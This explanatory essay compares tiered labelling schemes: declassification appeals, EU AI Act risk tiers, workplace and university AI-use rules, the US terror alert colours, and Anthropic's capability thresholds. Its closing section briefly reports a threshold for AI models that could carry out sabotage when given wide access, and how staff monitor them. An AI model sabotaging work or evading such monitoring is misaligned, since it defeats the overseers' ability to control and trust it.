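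Agencies usually black out the sensitive parts of a requested document and release the rest, whereas a pass-fail review would withhold it all. Even a page with most of its text blacked out counts as partly released. The figure of 8 percent is therefore a good sign that the process finds outdated labels, but it gives little indication of how many there are.

The process also handles few requests. In fiscal year 2017, agencies received 6,540 and closed 4,581. Another 20,556 had been waiting for more than a year, almost all at the National Archives and its presidential libraries.

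The appeals panel is far smaller still. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 because they did not qualify or the requester had withdrawn them. It received 34 new appeals and had about 1,200 waiting.

| Assumption | Time to clear 1,200 appeals |
|---|---|
| 14 decisions a year, no closures or new appeals | 86 years |
| 14 decisions and 44 closures a year, no new appeals | 21 years |
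| 14 decisions, 44 closures and 34 new appeals a year | 50 years |

In fiscal year 2022, the panel decided 21 appeals, closed 10 and received 19. At those rates, clearing the backlog would have taken a century. An appeal that the panel decided in 2024 was numbered 2014-030, which suggests that it had waited about ten years. It concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the panel released all the documents in full.

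In 2022 six people accounted for nearly 80 percent of the queue, so it is not a typical sample of public demand. ISOO wants the panel to put appeals of the greatest public interest first. Even if the panel started with the roughly 240 appeals from everyone else, they would take about 17 years at 14 decisions a year. Frequent requesters may be the people who know the archives best, so the panel would do better to rank appeals by the documents requested than by who requested them.

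### The panel's new rules

More than half of the appeals waiting at the panel are there because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A requester can go straight to the panel if the agency hasn't answered within a year, or hasn't decided an internal appeal within 180 days. Agencies that miss these deadlines therefore shift their work to a panel with much less capacity.

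Under rules issued on 17 August 2026, the panel can vote to send such cases back to the agency, which then gets a further year, or a further 180 days for an internal appeal, plus up to 30 days for the notification. The panel's staff will track the cases, but the notice (ISOO, 2026) sets no penalty for missing the second deadline. Sending cases back is reasonable because the panel can't do the agencies' work for them, but it leaves the decision with an agency that has already failed to make it.

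The rules on precedent are more promising because the panel will look for rulings that can settle several appeals at once. If each of its 14 rulings a year settled ten appeals, and closures and new appeals stayed at their 2024 levels, the panel would clear the queue in about eight years instead of 50.

Agencies must also update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, and the panel's staff will ask them to confirm that they have. A ruling on one old document could then prevent the same needless label on thousands of new ones. This would combine the independence of the panel, which has little capacity, with the reach of the guides, which affect millions of labels but are mostly reviewed by their own agencies. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether agencies will comply.

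### Why insiders succeed less often

Employees with access to classified information see many more secret documents than the public does, but their challenges to classification labels usually fail. They brought 722 challenges in fiscal year 2010, and 16 percent of these changed the label at least in part. In fiscal year 2017 they brought 721, and 8 percent succeeded. The six main intelligence agencies reported only three challenges in total that year.

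The contrast with public requests is partly misleading. Insiders often challenge labels on recent documents, which are more likely to be sensitive. Some also argue that a label is too low, or that an unmarked document should be secret, so rejecting a challenge can leave information more open than accepting it would.

But insiders who challenge a label risk annoying a colleague, which a historian at a university doesn't have to worry about. In 2017 about a quarter of agencies had no formal procedure for challenges.

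### Does success require someone who can overrule the labeller?

Steven Aftergood, whose article for FAS drew on his study of successful reforms, thinks power outside the agency is decisive. He argued in 2009 that a rule against classifying information in cases of doubt would be useless if only the classifier's doubt counted, but would work if the doubts of inspectors, judges or other overseers could overrule the classifier. He also wanted independent reviews of classification guides, with public participation.

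The reforms differed in who could release information and who could prevent it.

| Process | Who decides on release | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department review | The department, after public comment | The department; on some subjects, the Defense Department |
| Guide reviews | The agency that issued the guide | The same agency |
| 25-year deadline | In theory, nobody has to | Any agency whose information is in the document |
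| Request, first review | Usually the agency that created the document | The same agency, subject to appeal |
| Appeals panel | Representatives of several agencies | Only the President |

Aftergood's best evidence comes from the appeals panel. According to an older National Archives count, the panel released more information in 75 percent of the 2,407 documents it had acted on since 1996. Requesters choosing documents that were easy to release can't fully explain this, because agencies had usually already refused to release the same information. Time may explain some of it, since a secret that an agency rightly kept in 2014 could be harmless ten years later.

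The guide reviews and the 25-year deadline also fit his account. Agencies reviewed their own guides and mostly removed ones that nobody needed, and no outsider could force them to meet the deadline.

The other evidence is less favourable to giving outsiders a say. In the Energy Department's review, the department's own staff made the recommendations and the public could only comment. The Defense Department was the only outsider with real power, and it used that power to keep information secret, which is also the effect of referrals. Outsiders increase openness only if they can release information, not if they can just veto its release.

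Agencies also release most of what people request at the first review, before any outsider is involved. Between 1996 and 2017, they released at least some information in about 75 percent of the appeals they decided internally, the same share as the panel. These figures mix pages and whole documents, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, they suggest that having another person in the same agency review a decision can get a lot more information released, perhaps because that person knows the panel might review it next.

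A weaker version of Aftergood's claim fits the evidence better. Labels come off when someone who did not choose them has to decide whether to keep a particular item secret, and either has the authority to release it or has good reason to expect that a higher body will.

The main objection to outside review is that outsiders lack context. A harmless-looking date in a report might reveal to a foreign government which of its officials is a spy, and only the agency that runs the spy would recognize the risk. Judges seem to take this worry seriously. They can order the release of improperly classified records under the Freedom of Information Act, but they almost never overturn an agency's classification. Giving outsiders the power to overrule an agency is therefore not enough if they don't trust their own judgment.

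The panel deals with the objection better than a court can, because most of its members come from outside the agency concerned but are used to handling classified information. The members are drawn from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when its own information is under review.

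The panel doesn't always side with the requester. In 2024, on appeal, it upheld a classification that an employee had challenged at the National Security Agency, but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the panel's releases later caused harm, so the record of how often it disagreed with agencies doesn't show how often it was right.

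### Reviews, expiry dates and appeals in AI rules

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list of high-risk uses needs to change. The Commission can add uses within the eight listed areas. It can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

This review has one advantage over the American guide reviews, because the Commission does not label individual products or pay for the duties. But the guide reviews show how a review can become a formality. To avoid that, the Commission could publish its reasons for keeping each use on the list, and invite comments from companies and from people the systems affect.

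The Act puts expiry dates on the wrong group of systems. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor, which lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. A provider's claim to be exempt from the high-risk tier has no expiry date, even though exempted systems are the most likely to be labelled too low. An exemption could stay in the database for years after an update had made it wrong.

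A law could make exemptions lapse after, say, two years unless the provider renewed them. Much would depend on what happened when nobody acted, as it did under the 25-year rule, where American agencies that failed to finish their reviews kept their secrets. If a lapsed exemption automatically put the system in the high-risk tier, the provider would have a strong reason to renew on time, and a shortage of regulators wouldn't cause a backlog. Some of the paperwork would fall on honest companies with harmless products, so the renewal form should be short when nothing has changed.

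The AI Act only partly provides for outside appeal. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the rules can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can reclassify a system. This meets Aftergood's condition, because the authority didn't choose the label and can change it. But the Act doesn't guarantee the complainant a ruling on the label by a fixed date. If complaints are common, authorities could also develop a queue like the appeals panel's. Publishing each decision as a precedent, and adding it to the Commission's guidelines, would help them settle similar cases together.

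American federal rules offer less. The memorandum on agencies' use of AI provides for appeals against harmful decisions only when the agency has labelled the AI use high-impact. If an agency wrongly left off that label, the people affected would lose this protection because of the mistake they needed to challenge. AI developers' capability thresholds have no general equivalent of the appeals panel, since the company normally decides which threshold its model has reached.

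An appeal also depends on people knowing what to challenge. A historian can often identify a secret document from a footnote or a catalogue. A rejected job applicant in the EU could look for the employer's software in the public database of exempted systems, if they knew its name and the provider had registered it.

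## Do tiered rules for AI use at work and in universities hold?

Employees and students often decide for themselves which tier a use of AI belongs in. These decisions usually leave no record that outsiders can look up, whereas exempted systems are listed in the EU's database. Employers and universities can ask people to follow the rules voluntarily or build the rules into software and exams. Figures from universities suggest that many students ignore voluntary rules.

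### Lists of uses and data labels

A common design sorts uses of AI into allowed, allowed with approval, and forbidden. A company might let staff use a chatbot to tidy up an email, require approval for using it to analyse customer records, and forbid using it to decide whom to dismiss. United Arab Emirates University has a similar list for students, with prohibited, assistive and integral uses, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026).

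Another design uses each document's data label, such as Public or Confidential, to determine which AI tools may process it. This only works if people have a suitable tool for sensitive material. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, blocked the public version of ChatGPT for most employees in 2025, but it also had DHSChat, an internal chatbot set up to keep what they typed inside federal networks.

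### One request, several answers

Suppose a company uses both designs, and a manager there wants a chatbot to summarise 60 written complaints from staff about their supervisors. The rule that applies under the company's list depends on how the manager describes the task.

| Description of the task | Answer under the list |
|---|---|
| Summarising a long document | Allowed |
| Analysing information about staff | Allowed with approval |
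| Evaluating individual employees | Forbidden |

All three descriptions could be honest. A good summary of the complaints would mention that eleven concern the same supervisor, which is already close to an evaluation. A manager in a hurry will probably choose the first description without anyone else seeing the choice.

The data label gives a different kind of answer.

| Data label | Public chatbot | Company's licensed chatbot | In-house system |
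|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | No | No | Yes |

The personnel office labelled the complaints Confidential, so the manager may use them only with the in-house system. But if the manager pastes them into a new document that the software labels Internal by default, the licensed chatbot will accept them. Deleting the names does not justify the lower label if a detail such as "the only electrician on the night shift" still identifies someone. The tool's category can also be unclear, because the same chatbot may count as licensed on a company account and public on a personal one.

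The two designs prevent different harms. The data rule allows a manager to rank supervisors with the in-house system, and the list allows a manager to paste the complaints into a public chatbot just to summarize them. The company therefore needs both rules and should apply the stricter one when they differ.

The data rule is the easier of the two to enforce. Software can read a label and block an upload, but it can't easily tell why someone wants a summary. The purpose can also change within a conversation. If the manager reads the summary and then types "Which supervisor should I worry about?", the task moves from the top of the list to the bottom, while the data label and the tool stay the same. A rule about the output, such as "may list themes; may not name individuals", would be easier to check, because an auditor could compare it with what the chatbot wrote.

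### The acting cyber chief and ChatGPT

A case from the US government shows how an exception can weaken a data rule. On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) says Politico relied on four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Only part of their account is confirmed.

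| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Did he have permission to use ChatGPT? | Yes. CISA confirmed it and called the use "short-term and limited" |
| Does CISA normally block ChatGPT? | Yes, unless it approves an exception |
| Did he upload the marked documents? | The officials said so; the CISA statements that TechRepublic quotes don't confirm it |
| When did it happen? | The officials said that sensors detected uploads in August 2025; CISA said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July |
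| What did the department's review conclude? | Unclear |

Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala nine days after the report to ask whether it was accurate. In late February the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. In *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), Axios still wrote that he had "reportedly" uploaded the files. Axios linked the move to wider concern about his qualifications, and a senior official praised his work, so the move doesn't confirm the uploads.

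The senator also asked what the permission's "short-term and limited" scope was and whether anyone had given Gottumukkala guidance about it. These questions are useful for any exception, because permission to use a tool doesn't settle which documents may go into it. If the exception named only ChatGPT, Gottumukkala and the officials who complained could have read it differently in good faith. CISA said he had used the tool "with DHS controls in place", which doesn't show whether the controls covered documents with this marking.

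If the officials are right, the case also shows an advantage of data rules, because automatic sensors detected the uploads and raised several alerts. It would have been much harder for software to detect that a manager had described an evaluation as a summary. But an alert is less useful than a block, because the text has already left the network by the time anyone reads the alert.

The marking was one of the outdated labels that Controlled Unclassified Information was meant to replace. An employee who had learned only the new label might not know what the old one required.

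The department's penalties encourage caution. An employee who exposes sensitive information can face retraining, suspension or loss of a security clearance, while TechRepublic mentions no penalty for refusing a harmless use of AI. As the earlier account of secrecy officials would predict, the department blocks public chatbots by default. The block stops people from using ChatGPT even on material that is already public, although an internal chatbot reduces that loss.

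One senior official's conduct can't show how common unapproved use is among ordinary employees. Network records miss what people do on their own phones, and in a plain survey, people may not admit to breaking a rule. An employer could get a better estimate by asking employees whether they have used an unapproved tool and having each one secretly toss a coin before answering. Employees who toss heads would answer "yes", and those who toss tails would answer truthfully, so no single "yes" would incriminate anyone. If 65 percent answered "yes", about 50 points would come from employees who tossed heads. The other 15 would come from the half who tossed tails, so about 30 percent of employees would have used an unapproved tool.

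### Traffic lights and the AI Assessment Scale

Many universities tell students how much AI they may use with a traffic-light system, in which red means none, amber means some uses and green means free use. In 2023, Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh developed a more detailed version, the AI Assessment Scale, in which a teacher chooses one of five levels for each piece of work. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) calls it the most prominent framework of its kind, with translations into over thirty languages.

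Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) set out the original levels in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*. The last column below follows from each level's rule.

| Level | What the student may do | What a marker would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing with AI | Whether the student used AI at any point |
| 2. Ideas and structure | Brainstorm and outline with AI, but submit no AI content | Whether AI produced any of the final text |
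| 3. Editing | Improve their own work with AI, and attach the original | Whether the original is really the student's |
| 4. Task completion | Use AI for specified parts, cite it and evaluate the result | Whether the evaluation is the student's |
| 5. Full AI | Use AI throughout, without saying where | Nothing about AI use |

The middle levels are especially hard to check. Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't enforce level 3, because it would flag essays that AI had polished, which is allowed, along with essays that AI had written, which is not. Having students attach their original draft helps somewhat, but they can ask a chatbot to write a clumsy first draft too.

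Real detectors make many mistakes. Ansari cites a test of 14 detection tools, none of which reached 80 percent accuracy, and another study in which detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of essays by non-native English writers. Both studies date from 2023, and both AI writing and the detectors have improved since. People may do no better. In a small experiment at two British universities, markers' accuracy in spotting work with AI input ranged from 33 to 86 percent.

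Ansari examined 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and found that 31 defined categories of AI use while only four banned it by default. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them. An AI model proposed the coding and Ansari alone finalised it. Nearly half the documents are British, so the counts don't represent universities worldwide. They still show that tiered rules can spread even when universities have no reliable way to check whether students follow them.

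### Rules that students are free to ignore

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that this is a basic flaw in such schemes. They call a change to an assessment "discursive" if it only gives students instructions, which they can ignore, and "structural" if it alters the task itself. Their summary for the news site Stuff (2025) gives two examples. Telling students to use AI only for editing a take-home essay is discursive, while replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks is structural. Similarly, a university can tell students not to use AI when they write code, or it can hold a live, assessed conversation about the choices they made.

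Carrigan (2026) notes in a commentary on the paper that traffic-light labels, the AI Assessment Scale and student declarations are all discursive by this definition. Corbin and colleagues think the traffic-light image makes matters worse by creating an "enforcement illusion". Real traffic lights work partly because drivers face cameras, police and other cars, but a red label on an essay question has no such enforcement. A university may then treat a mark as proof of unaided ability even though it only asked students to work unaided.

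This argument is based on how the rules work and does not measure how many students break them. Its central factual claim is hard to dispute, and Furze (2024), who co-wrote the scale, had conceded it a year earlier. He wrote in *AIAS* that "permitting any AI use essentially permits all AI use" and compared the middle levels to an honour code. Some institutions had attached percentages to the levels, such as 20 percent AI at level 2, which no marker could measure.

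Liu and a colleague, Bridgeman, had already argued in 2023 that there was no "viable middle ground" between supervised work and work in which students may use AI freely. Perkins and colleagues replied that their scale was meant to support conversations about appropriate use and to prompt teachers to redesign their assessments. They also dropped the traffic-light colours, partly because red suggested a ban and green suggested success.

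The reply to the 2025 paper was even more conciliatory. In *Five principles for rethinking assessment with gen AI*, Furze (2025) agreed "entirely" that structural changes were necessary but insisted that talking to students should also be a priority. The first major pitfall listed in *How (not) to use the AIAS* (Furze, 2025), published a month later, was using the scale as a security tool. Furze wrote that teachers should choose a level and then redesign the instructions, the evidence students must provide and the marking criteria to fit it.

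This defence works for the scale as its authors now describe it, but less well for the scale as universities use it. The University of Stirling tells students that the scale supports consistency and fairness by "setting out boundaries". But a student who respects a boundary that others ignore may get a lower mark as a result, which is unfair. Furze accepts some of the blame for such misunderstandings, and *Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026) describes how frameworks become distorted as they spread.

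The instructions still have some value. Students who want to behave well learn from them what the teacher expects, and the university has grounds to act when it finds a clear violation. Corbin and colleagues' objection is strongest when a university uses the resulting marks to certify what students can do alone.

### A fall in misconduct that began too early

The scale's best-known trial was at British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students. Furze, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action*, report that the university banned AI in written work in January 2023, designed its version of the scale that August and applied it from October. Level 3 became the standard for take-home work. Teachers could set level 1 only for exams, professional bodies' assessments or live demonstrations. Outside English language programmes, level 2 usually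 needed a discipline leader's approval.

| Semester | Rule | Submissions | AI misconduct cases | Other misconduct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Ban | 1,722 | 112 (6.50%) | 33 (1.92%) |
| April 2023 | Ban | 5,255 | 86 (1.64%) | 13 (0.25%) |
| July 2023 | Ban | 1,576 | 4 (0.25%) | 3 (0.19%) |
| October 2023 | Scale | 3,996 | 0 | 1 (0.03%) |
| January 2024 | Scale | 4,159 | 4 (0.10%) | 20 (0.48%) |

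AI misconduct fell from 6.5 percent of submissions to zero, but 96 percent of that fall happened before the scale was in use. Furze and colleagues attribute the early decline to students' growing awareness of the penalties. Students might also have become better at hiding their AI use, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

The university also changed what counted as misconduct. Under the ban, any use of AI in written work was an offence. Under level 3, students could edit with AI, and a teacher who thought a student had gone further could lower the mark without reporting a case. Some of the same behaviour therefore stopped being recorded as misconduct, even if everyone acted in good faith.

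Furze and colleagues argue that this policy change can't explain the fall in other kinds of misconduct, such as plagiarism. But most of that fall also came before the scale was introduced, and by January 2024 the rate had risen again to 0.48 percent, higher than in either of the last two semesters of the ban. Furze and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, crediting the scale with the decline in misconduct is speculative.

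Average grades were 5.9 percent higher in October 2023 than a year earlier, and pass rates rose by 33.3 percent. The researchers suggest that AI helped students who struggled to express themselves in English. That is plausible, but better marks don't show that students learned more. Ansari describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised maths practice scores by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by about 17 percent. A tutor version with safeguards raised practice scores further and avoided the drop.

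### Do students declare what they use?

Declarations measure compliance more directly. A study that Ansari cites found that 74 percent of students at one British business school did not complete a mandatory declaration of AI use on their coursework cover sheet. Some of them may have used no AI and thought they had nothing to declare, so the figure does not show that they broke the rules on AI.

A survey of 94 law students in Brazil gives a firmer clue. About 65 percent said they used AI, and 71 percent said they did not indicate in their work when they had used it. Even if the 71 percent included every student who didn't use AI, about 36 percent of the whole group, or more than half of the users, must have used it without saying so. The survey covers one faculty and doesn't establish that its students had to declare AI use, so it is evidence about disclosure more than about obedience to rules.

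Declaring AI use can also put honest students at a disadvantage, because the marker may ask how much of the work is their own, while a student who leaves the box empty probably faces no questions. More students might fill in the form if it were simple and honest answers were never used against them, though neither study tested this.

### What changing the task can do

A supervised exam depends less on students' honesty. Ansari describes a compulsory undergraduate course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one in 2025. The content, grading and examiner stayed the same. The failure rate rose to 18.4 percent, from between 2.1 and 5.7 percent in the previous four years.

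This result fits Corbin and colleagues' view that a take-home mark is poor evidence of what a student can do alone. It doesn't show that anyone cheated, because the old exam permitted AI. The researchers treat the result as an association, since other things changed at the same time, and some students may do worse under time pressure.

Structural changes also have drawbacks. Oral exams take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage students working in a second language. A room without technology can exclude disabled students who rely on it, and if they get an exemption, others may accuse them of gaming the system. Furze also warns that AI glasses and other wearables are making it harder to keep AI out of a supervised room. Structural rules can therefore become less effective too, and universities will need to check from time to time that their supervised exams still keep AI out.

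Curtis, another critic Ansari discusses, wants to keep a middle category and enforce its limits by combining several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari replies that a limit on AI in unsupervised work only adds friction unless the university also checks what the student understands. A short conversation with a random sample of students would be a reasonable compromise. If a teacher questioned 20 students in a class of 100, a student who submitted work they couldn't explain would have a one-in-five chance of being asked about it.

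### Different rules in different departments

Fourteen of Ansari's 55 documents leave the basic decision about AI to individual teachers or programmes. Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, for example, offer teachers a menu of sample policies. If each teacher picked one of three tiers at random, a student taking four courses would have a 1 in 27 chance of finding the same tier in all of them. Real teachers don't choose at random, but students may still have to learn a new rule for each course.

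Tier names don't help much because institutions use different schemes. University College London has three categories, the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa uses a four-level version of the AI Assessment Scale, and ZHAW, a Swiss university, has a nine-level glossary. The AI Assessment Scale's top level changed from "Full AI" to "AI Exploration" in the second version, but some schools and universities still use the first. Security teams had the same trouble with competing definitions of AMBER in the Traffic Light Protocol.

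Some of this variation is sensible. A language teacher may need to ban AI translation where a history teacher would allow it, because the two courses test different skills. Inconsistency is a failure only when teachers give different labels to tasks with the same purpose. A university can't tell from policy documents how often that happens, but it could find out by having two teachers in each department separately choose levels for the same assignments. It should also ask a few students to explain what each level permits, since teachers might agree on "level 3" while their students disagree about what counts as editing.

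## What happens when changing a level is costly to whoever decides?

A teacher who sets the wrong AI level for an essay can pick another next term, and few people will notice. Changing a level is harder when a whole country or a company's investors are watching. Lowering it risks blame for whatever happens next, and raising it makes people spend money. The US government had this problem with the colour-coded terrorism alert it ran from 2002 to 2011. AI developers now face a similar problem with their capability thresholds, except that they can also rewrite the thresholds.

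### Five colours, mostly yellow

The Homeland Security Advisory System began six months after the attacks of September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists the system's levels and what each required of federal agencies.

| Level | Stated risk of attack | Examples of required measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | Low | Train staff; assess buildings for weaknesses |
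| Blue (guarded) | General | Check emergency communications; review procedures |
| Yellow (elevated) | Significant | Watch critical sites more closely; coordinate emergency plans |
| Orange (high) | High | Admit only essential staff; consider cancelling public events |
| Red (severe) | Severe | Close public buildings; redirect transport |

The secretary of homeland security chose the level after consulting a council of senior officials. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen 2007) points out that the president's directive gave no test for telling a "high" risk from a "severe" one. An older federal plan had described the intelligence that would trigger each level.

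The national alert level started at yellow. Officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for 87 days in total by the Congressional Research Service's count. Later increases covered only financial firms in three areas, mass transit, or aviation, and the only red alert was for aviation. The national level was therefore yellow about 97 percent of the time, and it never fell to blue or green. The level for flights went to orange in August 2006 and was still orange more than four years later, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

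There seems to be no official explanation for why the lower levels went unused. The risk may really have been "significant" for nine years. But the definitions were so vague that a secretary could have defended either blue or yellow, and only blue would have looked like a mistake after an attack. Shapiro and Cohen discuss some scholars who suspected that the system served partly to protect officials from blame.

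Red was hard to use for a different reason. An unnamed official told the press that going from orange to red would mean closing public facilities and "could create a real panic". In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the government lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again once the war began. The public had reason to think that the danger had passed.

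### Who paid for orange

A survey of 145 cities put the extra cost of a heightened alert at $70 million a week, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, the five national alerts would have cost about $870 million. Federal agencies spent proportionally much less. GAO found that their extra costs were generally below 1 percent of their 2003 homeland security funding, although the figures were imprecise. Cities therefore paid much of the cost of an alert level that the secretary chose.

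Some cities and states did less in response to later alerts. Shapiro and Cohen recount that police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level only the first time. Among the public, 73 percent could name the current colour in March 2003, but only 9 percent reported changing their daily routines because of the alerts.

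Some officials also wanted the level higher. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, recalled after leaving office that some people had been "really aggressive about raising it" on evidence he thought weak. Research cited by Shapiro and Cohen found that George W. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 3 percent after increases in the level. This would have given his administration a reason to raise the level, but it doesn't show that anyone raised it to gain approval, and Ridge's account shows that officials sometimes refused to raise it.

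A simple example shows what happens when changing a level carries its own cost. Suppose a high level costs the secretary 1 unit a month in complaints, and an attack during a low level would cost 100 units in blame. If changing the level cost nothing, the secretary would choose the high level whenever the monthly chance of an attack was above 1 percent. Now suppose that announcing an increase costs 1 extra unit, and that the blame doubles if the secretary has lowered the level. With p as the chance of an attack, the secretary raises the level if

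100 × p > 1 + 1, or p > 2%,

and lowers it if

200 × p < 1, or p < 0.5%.

When the risk is between 0.5 and 2 percent, the level doesn't change. Two months with the same risk can therefore have different labels, and a reader can't tell whether "high" describes the present danger or an earlier one that nobody wanted to declare over.

Officials can also leave the level alone and change what it means. In September 2003 the department decided to go to orange only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". Ridge said the country had become safer, so the bar should be higher than a year earlier. Shapiro and Cohen find this hard to reconcile with the wording of the levels, which had not changed. The department departed from the stricter rule after the London bombings of July 2005, when the next secretary, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for mass transit while saying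 he had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States.

### A review in 2009, and an alert that nobody issued

A task force of former officials, mayors, governors and security specialists reviewed the system in 2009. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force's members felt the level went up but the system had no clear way to bring it down. They split evenly over whether to keep colours or other grades. If the government kept them, the task force wanted three levels instead of five, "guarded" as the normal state, and alerts for particular regions or industries. The secretary would have to explain publicly why a raised level should stay raised.

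During the call, one council member said he thought New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been at "permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman, William Webster, replied that most of the country was at yellow. If a department adviser could be unsure of the colour, travellers who heard it at airports probably were too.

Under the replacement, which began in 2011, there was normally no alert in effect. Officials could issue an "elevated" alert for a credible but general threat, or an "imminent" one for a specific and impending threat. Salisbury University explained to its staff and students that each alert had an end date, which officials could extend if the threat changed or new information came in. In the example above, an end date removes the extra blame for lowering the level, because the alert expires without anyone having to declare the danger over.

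This solved the problem of levels that stay high, but the Department of Homeland Security then issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, Secretary Jeh Johnson said the trigger was "a pretty high bar" (FedScoop's *DHS will update terror alert system, to lower bar on warnings*). John Cohen, a former official who had managed the system, disputed that it had never been used and said it had sent advisories (*Jeh Johnson wrong on DHS terror alert system*). He and Johnson may have been counting different things. The department's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* specifically says that it had never issued an "Alert", because no threat had reached the required level.

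Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis, concluded that the first system lacked credibility and the second had issued no alerts. When a scheme has a strict trigger and nothing below it, officials can only raise an alarm or say nothing. The department later added a lower notice for general trends, the "Bulletin", which let officials warn people without claiming that an attack was likely.

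### How developers' thresholds work

Anthropic published the first policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed. Caputo and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers mostly run the process themselves, with some help from government and outside testers. Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes to its policy, with reasons, so outsiders can follow how its thresholds have moved.

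Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| A model crosses the threshold if it could | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filter requests, vet users who need exemptions, test for ways round the filters, guard against theft |
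| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, seek outside review |

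Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do in response. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

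Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to a fixed set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), when a model crossed a threshold. ASL-2 was the ordinary set. ASL-3 was stricter and added filters to block help with weapons and better protection against theft. The company left the higher levels largely undefined. It still uses the names for safeguards already in place, but for future models it now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

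Anthropic promises to delay its own work in two situations. The first is if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for AI research. The second is if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Both conditions depend on what the company can find out about its rivals.

### What changed, and in which direction

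Anthropic has revised the definitions or consequences of its thresholds six times since the start of 2025.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the one for AI research in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | The few employees able to steal a model barely affect the risk |
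| February 2026 | Replaced fixed safeguards for future models with reports, goals and industry recommendations | Thresholds proved ambiguous, and one company can't meet the highest standards alone |
| April 2026 | Specified that AI must double the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new weapons | To match the threat more closely |
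| July 2026 | Ruled out counting AI's contribution if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

A numerical example shows what changed in July. Anthropic's illustration starts from a normal year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If progress without AI's help would instead have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and AI restored it to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace by fitting two threefold years into one. But the threshold would not be met, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue.

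That is a fair reading of "runaway", but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. According to the policy itself, earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, might be sensible.

### Two decisions near a boundary

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for some models. In its account of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when models came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. Biology was the main example. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available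 by the time they end.

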